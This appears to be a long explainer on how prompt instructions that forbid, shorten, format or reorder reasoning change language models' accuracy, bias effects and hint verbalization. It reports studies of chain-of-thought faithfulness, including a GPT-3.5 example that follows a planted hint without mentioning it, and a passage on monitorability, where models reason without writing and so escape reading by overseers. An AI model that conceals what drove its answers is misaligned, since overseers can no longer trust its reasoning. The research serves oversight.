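# How prompt instructions about reasoning change a language model's answers

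## What is a reasoning constraint, and how is its effect measured?

A large language model is a computer program that answers or continues a piece of text called the prompt. Besides a question, the prompt often includes an instruction about how to reach the answer, such as "think step by step" or "just give me the letter". A reasoning constraint is an instruction that forbids, shortens, shapes or reorders the reasoning that the model writes. It can change the answer even though the question stays the same, because of the way these models produce text.

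### How written steps reach the answer

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model uses the prompt and the text it has written so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Each token can therefore depend on all the tokens before it but none after it. If the model writes out a calculation before its answer, the answer can depend on that calculation as well as the question, whereas an answer written first can depend only on the question.

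The steps a model writes before its answer are called its chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) described it as "a coherent series of intermediate reasoning steps that lead to the final answer". They obtained these chains by putting a few worked examples into the prompt. One advantage they saw was that a model could spend more computation on a problem that needs more steps.

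He, Fan and colleagues (2026) make that idea precise in *Ceiling of a Task*. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, so the chain of operations behind any single token has a fixed length, however long the question is. Each token the model writes is fed back in for another pass through the layers, so a chain of T tokens gives T passes, each building on the last. They prove that on some tasks no fixed number of passes can raise accuracy above a certain level, which they call the task's ceiling. One such task is multiplying a long row of elements of a mathematical group, which resembles keeping track of cards through a long series of shuffles. Small transformers that had learned to write down the running product solved it at every length tested, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain before the answer. On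 two sets of mathematics problems, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by between 52 and 82 percentage points.

The proof applies only to tasks with many dependent steps and, strictly speaking, only as their inputs grow long. A question that requires recalling one fact may need only a single pass. The models in the mathematics test had learned to rely on a chain of thought, so their losses are a poor guide to how much worse other models do when they answer directly.

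Besides adding computation, a chain's content influences the text that follows, so it can lead the model towards the right answer or away from it. A wrong sum in the second line becomes part of the text the model uses to write the third, and a weak argument for option B makes the model more likely to answer B.

A direct answer is one with no written reasoning before it. Free reasoning is written reasoning before the answer, with no limit on its length, form or content. A reasoning model is one whose developers have trained it by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that succeed) to write a long chain of thought before answering, whether or not the prompt asks for one. A prompt that constrains such a model's reasoning works against this training, often alongside a separate thinking setting.

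### The kinds of constraint

Here is an invented example question. A train leaves at 09:40, stops for 25 minutes on the way and arrives at 13:15. How long was it moving? The options are (A) 3 h 10 min, (B) 3 h 35 min, (C) 4 h and (D) 2 h 45 min. The right answer is A, and forgetting the stop gives B.

| Kind | Sample instruction | What comes before the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | "Reply with one letter and nothing else." | Nothing |
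| Be brief | "Reason in ten words at most, then give the letter." | A few words |
| Fixed format | "Fill in these fields: Facts, Calculation, Answer." | Reasoning that fits the fields |
| Answer first | "Give the letter, then explain your choice." | Nothing |
| Prescribed steps | "List the facts, work out what follows, then choose a letter." | Reasoning in a set order |
| Free reasoning | "Think for as long as you like, then give the letter." | Whatever the model writes |

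Free reasoning is hardly a constraint, but the table includes it as a baseline for the other five. Real prompts also mix kinds of constraint. One prompt in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) has the model give minimal explanation for simple problems and numbered, titled steps for complex ones. The constraint therefore varies from question to question, depending on which problems the model treats as simple.

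Prescribed steps need to be worded so that they don't reveal the solution. An instruction to subtract the departure time from the arrival time, then subtract the length of the stop, would reveal how to solve the train problem, and any gain would be little evidence about the effect of reasoning in steps. The template in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by using steps that would suit any problem: analyse the information, deduce intermediate conclusions, finalise the answer.

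The table has "nothing" in two rows, so an answer-first prompt should give much the same answers as an answer-only prompt. An explanation that comes after the letter cannot have influenced it. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of prompt, and a third, in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* They had three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) play American survey respondents and say how far they would support affordable housing near their homes. Each prompt came in three forms: choice only, choice and then a brief explanation, and explanation and then choice.

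| Model | Choice first: agreement with choice only | Explanation first: agreement with choice only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

The prediction holds well for Qwen and Gemma. Phi-4 changed about a fifth of its choices even when the explanation came afterwards. This could be due to the different wording of the prompt or to chance, since each run was a new random sample. Reasoning first changed the choices, but because they were opinions, the figures don't measure whether it improved them.

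This account does not apply to diffusion language models. They fill in a passage over several rounds, not strictly from left to right, so an answer at the top of the page may not have been generated first.

### The basic experiment

Researchers measure a constraint's effect by giving the same model the same questions and changing only the instruction. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight models this way on 198 very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One instruction was "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer." Another was "Think step by step." Each model answered every question 25 times under each instruction, giving 4,950 answers per model per instruction.

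Repeated runs are necessary because random sampling can produce different answers to the same prompt. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests how well models operate particle-physics software, ran ten models through the same tasks five times under identical settings. Of the 280 model-task pairs, 49 changed between pass and fail at least once. Total scores varied much less because lucky passes on some tasks offset unlucky failures on others. On small tests, even the totals can vary. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, reports that almost nine in ten of its results varied by less than a point over three runs, but the standard deviation reached 4.2 points on one test of 100 questions. If two instructions are each run once on a test of that size, a three-point difference between them is weak evidence that one works better. Repeated runs also don't remove the uncertainty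 that comes from the choice of questions, so twenty-five runs on 198 science questions give a steady score only for those questions.

Repeated runs can also be scored in more than one way. Suppose a model answers each question correctly in 24 of 25 runs. Its average accuracy is 96%, but if a question counts only when every run is correct, the model scores zero. Meincke and colleagues report the average alongside the share of questions that a model got right in at least 51%, at least 90% and all of its runs. An instruction can raise one of these figures while lowering another.

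Changing only the instruction is difficult. Meincke and colleagues also had a condition with no reasoning instruction, but there they dropped the required answer format too, so a comparison with that condition changes two things at once. Models can also reason without being told to. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026), which deals with diffusion models, reports what the models wrote on a set of school mathematics problems. When told to answer directly, they produced a median of 4 tokens and never any reasoning. When told to think step by step, they produced a median of 284 tokens. When the instruction only fixed the wording of the last sentence, the median was still 277, and 96.4% of the outputs contained reasoning. Anyone who treated that last condition as direct answering would have compared two conditions in which the models reasoned, and concluded that reasoning makes no difference.

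Prompts that impose a fixed format tend to be long, which introduces a confound. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) compares an 82-character step-by-step prompt with a 1,774-character prompt that requires JSON, a layout of labelled fields for computer programs. If answers get worse under the second prompt, either the format or the number of demands could be the cause. The experiment therefore includes a 1,280-character prompt that requests the same analysis in ordinary prose. The difference in results between the short prompt and the long prose prompt measures the effect of the demands, while the difference between the long prose prompt and the JSON prompt measures the effect of the format.

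Length needs a control as well, since a chain of thought might help just by being long. *Intention Collapse* (2026) includes a "Babble" condition, in which the model writes about 100 words of loose mathematical musing and is instructed not to solve the problem.

### Three outcomes

Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right. Bias is different from accuracy, and researchers usually study it by adding a bias to the prompt. This injected bias is material that pushes the model towards one particular answer without being a good reason for it. The text or formatting that carries the bias is called the hint. For the train question, a hint might be the sentence "A professor of transport thinks the answer is B."

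Researchers normally make the hint point to a wrong option, so that they can tell whether a model followed the hint or knew the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) picks a wrong option at random for each question and uses it for all six types of hint. Otherwise, one type could seem stronger only because its wrong options were more tempting.

The bias effect is how much more often the model picks the hinted wrong option with the hint than without it:

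bias effect = (% picking the hinted wrong option with the hint) − (% picking it without the hint)

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and picks a given wrong option 8 times without a hint and 31 times with a hint towards it. The bias effect is 31 − 8 = 23 percentage points. The 8 is subtracted because the model would have made that many of those choices without the hint. The 23 is a net figure, since a few answers may have moved away from the hinted option while more moved towards it. With only 100 questions, the estimate is also imprecise. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 34 points.

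*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) calls this measure the "biased reasoning rate". When a user remarked that a certain wrong option might be right, GPT-3.5, an older model, picked that option 35.5% of the time, up from 12.5% without the remark, also a difference of 23 points. Its accuracy fell by less, from 61.7% to 48.0%, because some of the answers that changed were already wrong. The loss of accuracy therefore doesn't measure the size of the bias effect. It also makes sense to measure accuracy on prompts without a hint, because the bias affects accuracy on prompts with one.

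A model verbalizes a hint when its chain of thought says that the hint influenced the answer. GPT-3.5 failed to do this in an example from Chua and colleagues. Asked about oil spills, it reasoned that oil typically reduces the supply of nutrients, which supported option A. When the prompt hinted at B, it argued that oil can break down and increase the supply, and it did not mention the hint. Researchers differ in how explicit they require the verbalization to be. The instructions for writing model examples in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) rule out a vague remark about being "affected" and require an explanation of why the bias influenced the answer.

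Chua and colleagues counted verbalization among the answers that agreed with the hint. A direct answer has no chain of thought, so its verbalization rate is undefined rather than zero. The ideal rate is below 100%, because some answers that agree with the hint would have been the same without it. In the invented example, this is probably true of 8 of the 31 answers, so a model that reported the hint's influence only when there was one, and every time there was one, would report it in about 23 of them, or 74%. Even then, other tests would be needed to measure faithfulness, which is whether the rest of the chain reflects what produced the answer.

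The three outcomes can change separately. Suppose a model answers the train question under each of two instructions, 100 times without the hint about the professor and 100 times with it. The numbers are invented.

| | Be brief | Free reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer (A), no hint | 60 | 80 |
| Hinted answer (B), no hint | 10 | 5 |
| Hinted answer (B), with hint | 40 | 35 |
| B answers whose chain names the hint as an influence | 12 of 40 | 7 of 35 |
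| **Accuracy** | 60% | 80% |
| **Bias effect** | 30 points | 30 points |
| **Verbalization** | 30% | 20% |

Free reasoning makes this model much more accurate on the problem. The professor's hint sways its answers exactly as much as before, and the model acknowledges that influence less often. Its rate of choosing B with the hint falls from 40 to 35 entirely because its arithmetic improves, but someone who looked only at that rate might think the model had become more resistant to the hint.

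Chua and colleagues observed a different combination, though they trained the model further and left the instruction unchanged. After the training, the bias effect of the user's suggestion fell from 23 points to 3. Accuracy without a hint went from 61.7% to 59.4%, a change well within the margin of error. Verbalization, which they checked by hand on a few dozen answers per model, fell from 4% to zero. This may be because there was less influence to report, rather than because the model was leaving the influence out more often. The trained model picked the hinted option 15.6% of the time, while the original model picked it 12.5% of the time with no hint, so the hint probably had no influence on roughly four in five of those answers.

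## Are answers worse when a model is told not to reason?

Answers are usually worse if the question takes several steps to solve. The difference is smaller on questions that need fewer steps, and on some tasks reasoning lowers the score. The size of the difference also depends on what the answers are compared with, because many recent models reason even without being told to.

### From worked examples to one sentence

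In 2022, Wei and colleagues prompted models with worked examples. The same year, Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples and put "Let's think step by step" after the question. Other researchers then found a longer version through an automated search, which asks the model to work step by step "to be sure we have the right answer".

*A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models* (Hebenstreit, 2024) tested both sentences and seven other wordings on six models in early 2023. The test had 198 multiple-choice questions on common sense, school science and medicine, 33 from each of six collections. Some questions had two options and others five, so answers were scored with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for guessing. A score of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means every answer was right. GPT-4 scored 0.71 with the question alone, 0.80 with Kojima's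 sentence and 0.83 with the longer version. The average over all six models rose much less, from 0.49 to 0.51 and 0.53. A prompt that had the model write a dialogue between a professor and a student averaged 0.47, lower than the question alone.

The small average gain from Kojima's sentence came from one collection, StrategyQA, where the score rose from 0.24 to 0.46. Its yes/no questions require several unstated steps. On the other five collections, scores changed by 0.05 or less and fell slightly on average. Each collection has 33 questions, so these small changes could easily be due to chance.

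In the baseline condition, which Hebenstreit calls direct prompting, the model received only the question and the options, so it was still free to reason. The figures therefore show how adding a sentence to the prompt changed the default performance of 2023 models, not the effect of telling a model not to reason.

### A sum with and without written steps

Here is an invented problem. A bakery fills 14 trays with 12 rolls each, throws away 9 burnt rolls and packs the rest in bags of three. How many bags does it fill?

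A model that may reason can write three lines:

- 14 × 12 = 168 rolls
- 168 − 9 = 159 good rolls
- 159 ÷ 3 = 53 bags

By the second line, 168 is already in the text. The network can start again from its first layer with a plain subtraction, reading the product from the text instead of having to store it internally. Writing out the steps splits one harder problem into three easy ones.

If the model is told to give only the number, it has to produce 53 straight after the question. It must multiply, then subtract, then divide within one pass through its layers, because each step uses the previous result. It can hold 168 only in the internal values that one layer passes to the next. If the multiplication uses up most of the layers, too few remain to finish the calculation, and the model writes a number that only looks plausible.

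Some sums allow a shortcut. Fourteen trays of 12 rolls fill 14 × 4 = 56 bags, and the burnt rolls would have filled 3 of those, which leaves 56 − 3 = 53. The network can work out the 56 and the 3 in parallel, so it needs only two steps in sequence instead of three. A model that has learned such shortcuts can answer directly where a model that hasn't learned them fails, even if both have the same number of layers.

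If this account is right, direct answers should get worse as a problem needs more steps. Tang, Ou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Short-Path Prompting in LLMs*, using a set of school word problems called GSM8K. Models may have seen the original problems in training, so the researchers first changed the numbers and then rewrote the stories. They gave the new problems to two large open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, with the instruction "Please only provide the final answer." The models got about 70% of two-step problems right, but accuracy was more than 40% lower on problems with three or more steps. Without that instruction, the number of steps mattered much less.

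Llama at first seemed to handle problems of four to six steps, but its outputs showed that this was because it sometimes ignored the instruction and wrote out the steps. To prevent this, Tang and colleagues started the reply themselves with "The answer is" and an empty box, so that the model could only fill in the number. Accuracy in both models then fell steadily as the number of steps increased, to below 10% on six-step problems.

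The pattern is consistent with models doing a limited amount of computation per token, but it could have other causes. Problems with more steps also tend to be longer, and these models learned from worked solutions, so they have had little training in giving the result of a long calculation without first writing out the steps.

### What meaningless tokens add

Researchers use filler tokens, which add no information about the problem, to separate the benefit of extra computation from that of stored results. Filler can be dots or numbers in order. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) gives two other examples, "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text and a repetition of the user's question. If filler raises accuracy, the extra computation must be useful by itself, because the filler contains no results for the model to read.

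The network can work on the question at each filler dot and use that work when it produces the answer. But the next token is a dot whatever the result, so the result is not fed back into the first layer. Fifty dots therefore give the model fifty more places to compute in parallel, without extending the longest sequence of dependent operations. In the bakery sum, filler might help with the 56 and the 3, but it could not feed the 168 back into the first layer.

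In early experiments, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than with direct answers on common question-answering and mathematics tests. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* warned against assuming that larger models would fail in the same way, and some later models do gain. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, had to recall two numbers and add them. Fifty dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and fifty counting tokens raised Kimi's from 27.3% to 35.6%. The filler helped when it came between the question and the answer but not when it came before the question, as one would expect if a token can use only the text that precedes it.

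The gains from filler vary with the task and the kind of filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested the open-weight model Qwen3-235B on three artificial tasks and found that some filler beat answering with no reasoning, but none matched a written chain of thought. On one arithmetic task, the model scored close to 0% with every kind of filler. On multiplication, it already scored 90.6% after ten examples, and Fibonacci numbers added another 1.5%. Lists of animals, fruits or colours cut that score to almost zero. With those lists, the model often abandoned its short answer format and wrote long outputs, so the drop probably has little to do with computation.

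Smaller models behave just as irregularly on ordinary test questions. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) tested six kinds of inserted filler: spaces, line breaks, tabs, full stops, dashes and padding tokens (blanks that software uses to make texts equally long). One small model, SmolLM, did best with full stops on general knowledge and with line breaks on science. More than 64 padding tokens severely hurt the performance of every model but one. With several quantities of each filler tested, the best combination will score well partly by luck, so the evidence that filler can help is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps.

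Even Kimi's eight-point gain is small compared with the gain from writing out the steps of a multi-step arithmetic problem. Most of the benefit of a chain of thought seems to come from its content, at least on problems whose steps depend on each other.

### Which questions lose most

Older research is consistent with this. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) cites *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) and other work for the finding that chain of thought helps on mathematics, code and symbolic tasks, and that the gain varies greatly from task to task. Symbolic tasks involve manipulating symbols by fixed rules, as in formal logic.

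Tang and colleagues' results on four established tests show how wide the range is. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy with the plain question, then with a request for a short or immediate answer.

| Test | Llama, plain | Llama, short | Qwen, plain | Qwen, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 96.4 | 47.0 | 95.5 | 41.7 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 72.8 | 43.6 | 81.3 | 39.4 |
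| Mixed reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 86.8 | 64.6 | 85.8 | 67.2 |
| Science and mathematics exam questions (MMLU) | 84.3 | 72.8 | 88.7 | 79.9 |

The loss ranges from about 50 points on the school problems to about 10 on the exam questions. Guessing explains part of the difference. The puzzles and exam questions are multiple choice, so a model that cannot work out the answer will still sometimes pick the right letter, whereas a guess at the answer to a school problem is almost always wrong. A well-read student could also answer many of the exam questions from memory.

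The school problems are the easiest of the four for a model that can write out its reasoning, but its answers to them worsen the most when it can't. A problem can be simple for a person with a pencil and still be too hard for a model that has to answer at once. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't predict how much a model needs to reason, since the competition problems are harder but are affected less.

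### An instruction that adds little and one that removes a lot

Tang and colleagues also added "Let's think step by step" to the plain questions, which changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +3.4 points across the four tests and two models. The models were already reasoning without it. Their developers had trained them on worked solutions, and Tang and colleagues compare the effect of that training to a hidden step-by-step prompt after every question.

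Telling a model to "answer directly" therefore has a larger effect than telling it to "think step by step", because the model was going to reason anyway. In 2026, a study that compares only these two instructions will still find that reasoning has a large effect on a hard sum, and a reader could wrongly conclude that adding "think step by step" to a prompt is worthwhile.

How much the ban removes depends on its wording and on the model's obedience. Tang and colleagues tried six versions on their rewritten school problems:

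| Instruction | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| "Please only provide the final answer." | 38.4% | 46.3% |
| "Just tell me the result." | 38.4% | 39.6% |
| "Answer directly, no thinking required." | 38.6% | 87.0% |
| "Answer in the briefest way you can." | 38.7% | 93.1% |
| "Please respond as concisely as you can." | 67.7% | 93.4% |
| "A simple answer will do." | 93.3% | 94.7% |

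Llama was right 87% of the time after being told that no thinking was required. It probably reasoned anyway most of the time, since it solved fewer than 10% of the six-step problems when it had to answer immediately. A high score under "answer directly" can therefore mean either that a model answers well without reasoning or that it reasoned despite the instruction, and the only way to tell is to check its outputs. The next section covers requests for brevity along with limits on length.

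Tang and colleagues see the models' obedience as the problem to fix. They added a system prompt, a standing instruction that an application's developer places before the user's messages. It instructed the model to apologise when a user asked for only the answer to a logical problem, explain that a simple reply could not be correct, and then reason step by step. On the original school problems, when users asked for only the answer, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 41.7% to 95.4% and Llama's from 47.0% to 91.1%. They then collected replies of this kind, used a model in a second check to remove those that skipped the reasoning or contradicted themselves, and trained both models on the rest. After that training, both models reached about 95% without the system prompt.

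The drawback is that a user who asks for one number gets an apology and several lines of working. If a program reads the reply, this may be worse than a wrong number, because the program may fail altogether. The user actually wants a short reply on the screen, which an application can provide by letting the model reason and then displaying only the last line.

### Higher averages and fewer perfect scores

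The school problems are easy for any model that is allowed to write out its reasoning. Meincke and colleagues used harder questions, from a doctoral-level science set called GPQA Diamond, which show what reasoning does near the limit of a model's knowledge. They tested five models that were not reasoning models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) and three that were (o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). None of the eight is still a leading model.

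In the first group, average accuracy was generally higher with "Think step by step" than with the instruction to answer directly. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained the most, 13.5%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 11.7%. GPT-4o-mini gained the least, 4.4%, which could have been chance. These effects are much smaller than the 50 points on school arithmetic. Answering a doctoral science question often depends on knowing a particular fact, and writing out reasoning doesn't supply a fact the model lacks.

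Counting only the questions that a model got right in all 25 runs gave a different result. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1% on this stricter count, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. The other three models got significantly worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped by 17.2%, which means that a net 34 of the 198 questions went from always right to wrong at least once.

The average can rise while the strict count falls. Suppose, for example, that a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones.

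| | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right on an easy question | 100% | 98% |
| Chance of being right on a hard question | 20% | 50% |
| **Average accuracy** | 60% | 74% |
| **Questions right in all 25 runs** | 50% | about 30% |

A model that answers a question correctly 98% of the time has about a 60% chance (0.98^25) of getting it right in all 25 runs, so it does this on about 30 of the 50 easy questions. It improves a lot on the hard questions, but it almost never gets one right in all 25 runs.

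The extra slips probably come from random sampling of tokens. A direct answer takes one random draw, and on an easy question nearly all of the probability may be on the right letter. A chain of thought takes a draw at every token, perhaps several hundred, so there are many more chances to go wrong. Most users ask a question once, so the average is the relevant figure for them. The strict count matters more for a task that runs thousands of times and in which every mistake is serious.

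Tang and colleagues ran a similar check and got the opposite result. They turned their school problems into multiple-choice questions and put the four options in all 24 possible orders. When told not to reason, Llama gave the same answer in at least 12 orders on 80% of the problems, but in all 24 orders on only 20%. When it could reason freely, the share stayed stable as the required number of orders rose. The two findings are compatible. Tang and colleagues changed the order of the options, which easily sways a model that is guessing. Meincke and colleagues asked the same question each time, and a model can keep giving the same direct answer whether or not it has a good basis for it, so consistency over repeated runs is a weak sign of knowledge.

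The three reasoning models hardly benefited from being told to think step by step. Average scores rose by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, but fell by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose count of perfect records also fell by 13.1%. These models probably still did much of their built-in reasoning when told to answer directly. If so, they reasoned before answering in both conditions.

Reasoning also takes time. In the first group of models, a step-by-step answer took 35% to 600% longer than a direct one, or an extra 5 to 15 seconds. In the reasoning models, the sentence added 20% to 80%, or 10 to 20 seconds. Meincke and colleagues conclude that the gains are rarely worth the time. That seems right for the reasoning models. It is harsh for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gained 13.5% on very hard questions by taking a few more seconds, and many people with such a question would happily wait that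 long.

When Meincke and colleagues gave no instruction about reasoning, the models still wrote some short reasoning before the answer in most cases, which supports Tang and colleagues' finding. Meincke and colleagues therefore warn that asking for only the answer can lower accuracy by suppressing reasoning that the models would have done anyway. They also tried other wordings of the step-by-step instruction, but these made a negligible difference.

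### Where reasoning lowers the score

Unlike the tests so far, which score whether a model reaches the right conclusion, the widely used IFEval test scores whether it follows rules such as writing without commas or using at least 400 words. It has 541 prompts, with rules that a program can check. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares models' IFEval results with and without an instruction to reason first. Of 14 models, 13 followed fewer rules when they reasoned. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%.

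That fall is unusually large. Most other models lost between 3 and 9 points, and two of the strongest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, lost less than one. Every model did worse with reasoning on ComplexBench, a second test in which the rules depend on one another, but the same Llama model lost only 0.9 points there. Models with built-in reasoning also showed small losses. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval with thinking off and 90.2% with it on.

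Li and colleagues checked the answers by hand to see what went wrong. Often the model had planned the content of its reply at length but overlooked a simple mechanical rule, such as a word limit. In other cases it added something helpful that the rules forbade, such as an English translation in a reply meant to be entirely in another language. Reasoning did help with some rules, such as producing valid JSON and using the letter q six times.

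They also offer a partial explanation based on attention, the weight a transformer gives each earlier token when it computes the next one. After a chain of thought, the models gave less attention to the words in the prompt that stated the rules, which may be a cause of the failures. But attention also has to spread over the hundreds of tokens that a chain of thought adds before the answer, so some of the decline would occur even if the chain of thought did no harm.

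Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide, for each prompt, whether reasoning would help the model. On IFEval, it raised Llama 3 8B's score from 59.0% with reasoning to 69.7%, but the model scored 75.2% when it never reasoned. Most of the other models also scored higher without reasoning than with the classifier. For simple formal rules, leaving out the reasoning usually gave the best results and took the least computation.

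Prompting a model to reason changes the wording of the prompt as well as the reasoning. Senthil Kumar avoided this by using Qwen3 models, whose built-in thinking can be switched on or off without changing the model or the prompt. In all five model sizes, thinking lowered the share of IFEval prompts for which the model followed every rule, by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. Among four Hunyuan models, it raised the share in three and left it unchanged in one. In these comparisons, the average harm from thinking is small and doesn't extend to every family of models.

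Many individual results changed in ways the average doesn't show. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, thinking turned 26 failures into passes and 29 passes into failures, a net loss of three prompts out of 541. Across the five Qwen3 sizes, the result changed for between 10% and 20% of prompts. Thinking may not have caused every change, because even a harmless edit to a prompt can change whether a borderline answer passes, and the experiment did not include such an edit for comparison.

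Whether thinking helps or hurts depends on the rule. Senthil Kumar sorted the rules into groups after seeing the Qwen3 results. With thinking, Qwen3 did 5.3 points better on rules that require counting or coordinating parts of the whole reply, but 8.5 points worse on rules about exact local form, which a single stray comma can break. Sorting by outcome guarantees some difference of this kind, so the more important evidence comes from applying the same groups, unchanged, to four Hunyuan models. All four showed the same split, with gains of 11 to 20 points on the first group and losses of 5 to 10 on the second.

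Part of the loss on exact rules occurs because thinking sometimes makes the final reply longer, which gives the model more chances to break a rule. Among pairs of replies with similar lengths, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. That comparison leaves out the replies whose length changed most, so it doesn't show precisely how much of the loss comes from length.

In the Qwen3 models, longer thinking was only weakly linked to failure, with slightly more failures on the counting and coordinating rules and slightly fewer on the exact ones. Thinking too much therefore does not seem to explain the failures. They also did not come from forgetting the rule, which the models had apparently considered and then not carried out. Senthil Kumar used a program built for ranking search results to score how closely each model's thinking dealt with the rule. On the counting and coordinating rules,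 the average score was highest in the cases where thinking had turned a pass into a failure.

### How good direct answers are now

Most of these measurements come from models that newer ones have overtaken, and models are getting better at answering without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied this ability. According to Inc. Russia, it covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The researchers were interested in oversight, because the more a model can work out without writing, the less a person can learn about what it is doing by reading its chain of thought.

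They found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has a lower perplexity. The base model is the network before its developers train it to act as an assistant, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts text. This suggests that direct answers improve as a by-product of general progress. The bakery sum shows how this could happen: a better network may find the route with two steps in sequence, where a weaker one needs three.

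OpenAI also found that some changes to a model's architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought. A model's design limits how much it can compute for each token, and designers can raise that limit. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed its models to let them compute for longer before producing each token. Telling such a model to give only the number would remove less of its computation than it did in the models that Tang and colleagues tested, and the model might finish a sum of three or four steps before producing the first digit.

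The open-weight models measured in 2026 are still erratic without written steps. Qwen3-235B multiplied correctly nine times out of ten but failed almost completely on another arithmetic task, and Kimi K2 got about a quarter of its two-number additions right without filler text. Telling the newest models not to reason would probably reduce their accuracy by less than the 50 points lost on school problems, but users still have good reason to let a model write out its steps when a calculation takes several.

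## What do limits on length, format and order do?

A prompt can let a model reason and still limit how much it writes, which layout it uses and where the answer goes. Shortening the reasoning usually lowers accuracy only slightly until the model starts to leave out steps. Requiring a format makes some models perform much worse and barely affects others. If the answer has to come first, the model answers directly and then adds an explanation.

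### Asking for fewer words

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, compared 31 instructions, most of them meant to shorten the reasoning. Some limited the number of words, tokens or steps. Others changed the style, for example by forbidding proper grammar. The table gives accuracy on 500 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

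| Instruction | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only give the final answer." | 42% (10) | 48% (8) | 43% (20) |
| "Think step-by-step." | 81% (586) | 81% (324) | 74% (552) |
| "Be concise." | 80% (415) | 78% (227) | 77% (443) |
| "Only use bullet points." | 75% (185) | 76% (167) | 70% (194) |
| "Only use numbers or equations." | 79% (222) | 77% (130) | 63% (304) |
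| "Do not use proper grammar." | 79% (189) | 77% (173) | 68% (217) |

The instruction "Be concise" lowered scores by at most three points, which could be chance, but it saved only 20% to 30% of the tokens. When told to ignore grammar, GPT-4o wrote two thirds less and lost just two points. The same kinds of instructions worked less well on Llama, which lost 11 points when told to use only numbers or equations.

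Asking for concise replies can also hurt performance. In tests by Tang and colleagues, such a request hurt Qwen badly but hardly affected Llama. A model can respond by writing less about each step or by skipping steps, and the user can't tell from the prompt which it will do.

Budgets have a similar weakness, because a model that writes one token at a time cannot reliably count how much it has written. Lee, Che and Peng found that models often missed the exact limit, although the limit still changed the length a great deal. Unlike a budget in the prompt, a cap in the software cuts the reply off. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to solve 100 competition problems in a long JSON layout with a cap of 2,048 tokens. It hit the cap on 49 and got 45 of those wrong. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, its accuracy rose from 52.5% to 84.0%. Someone who saw only the first figure could easily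 blame the layout for errors caused by the cap.

### Five words per step

In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) limited the length of each step instead of the whole reply. They told models to think step by step using at most five words per step, with no limit on the number of steps. Nothing enforced the five-word limit. In one example, a boy has 20 lollipops, gives some away and has 12 left. An ordinary chain of thought restates the problem over several lines before subtracting, while the draft is just "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8".

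They tested this on GSM8K, the set of school word problems that Tang and colleagues also used. Most runs included worked examples, and the researchers wrote the short drafts in the Chain of Draft examples by hand. The table again gives accuracy, with average tokens in brackets.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Chain of Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with examples | 53.3% | 95.4% (205) | 91.1% (44) |
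| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with examples | 64.6% | 95.8% (190) | 91.4% (40) |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 56.9% | 94.8% (278) | 84.4% (76) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | 61.9% | 90.4% (249) | 65.5% (74) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.9% | 70.7% (195) | 52.5% (98) |
| Zoom SLM 2.3B | 5.9% | 77.7% (129) | 50.9% (56) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 7.2% | 59.1% (236) | 43.1% (41) |
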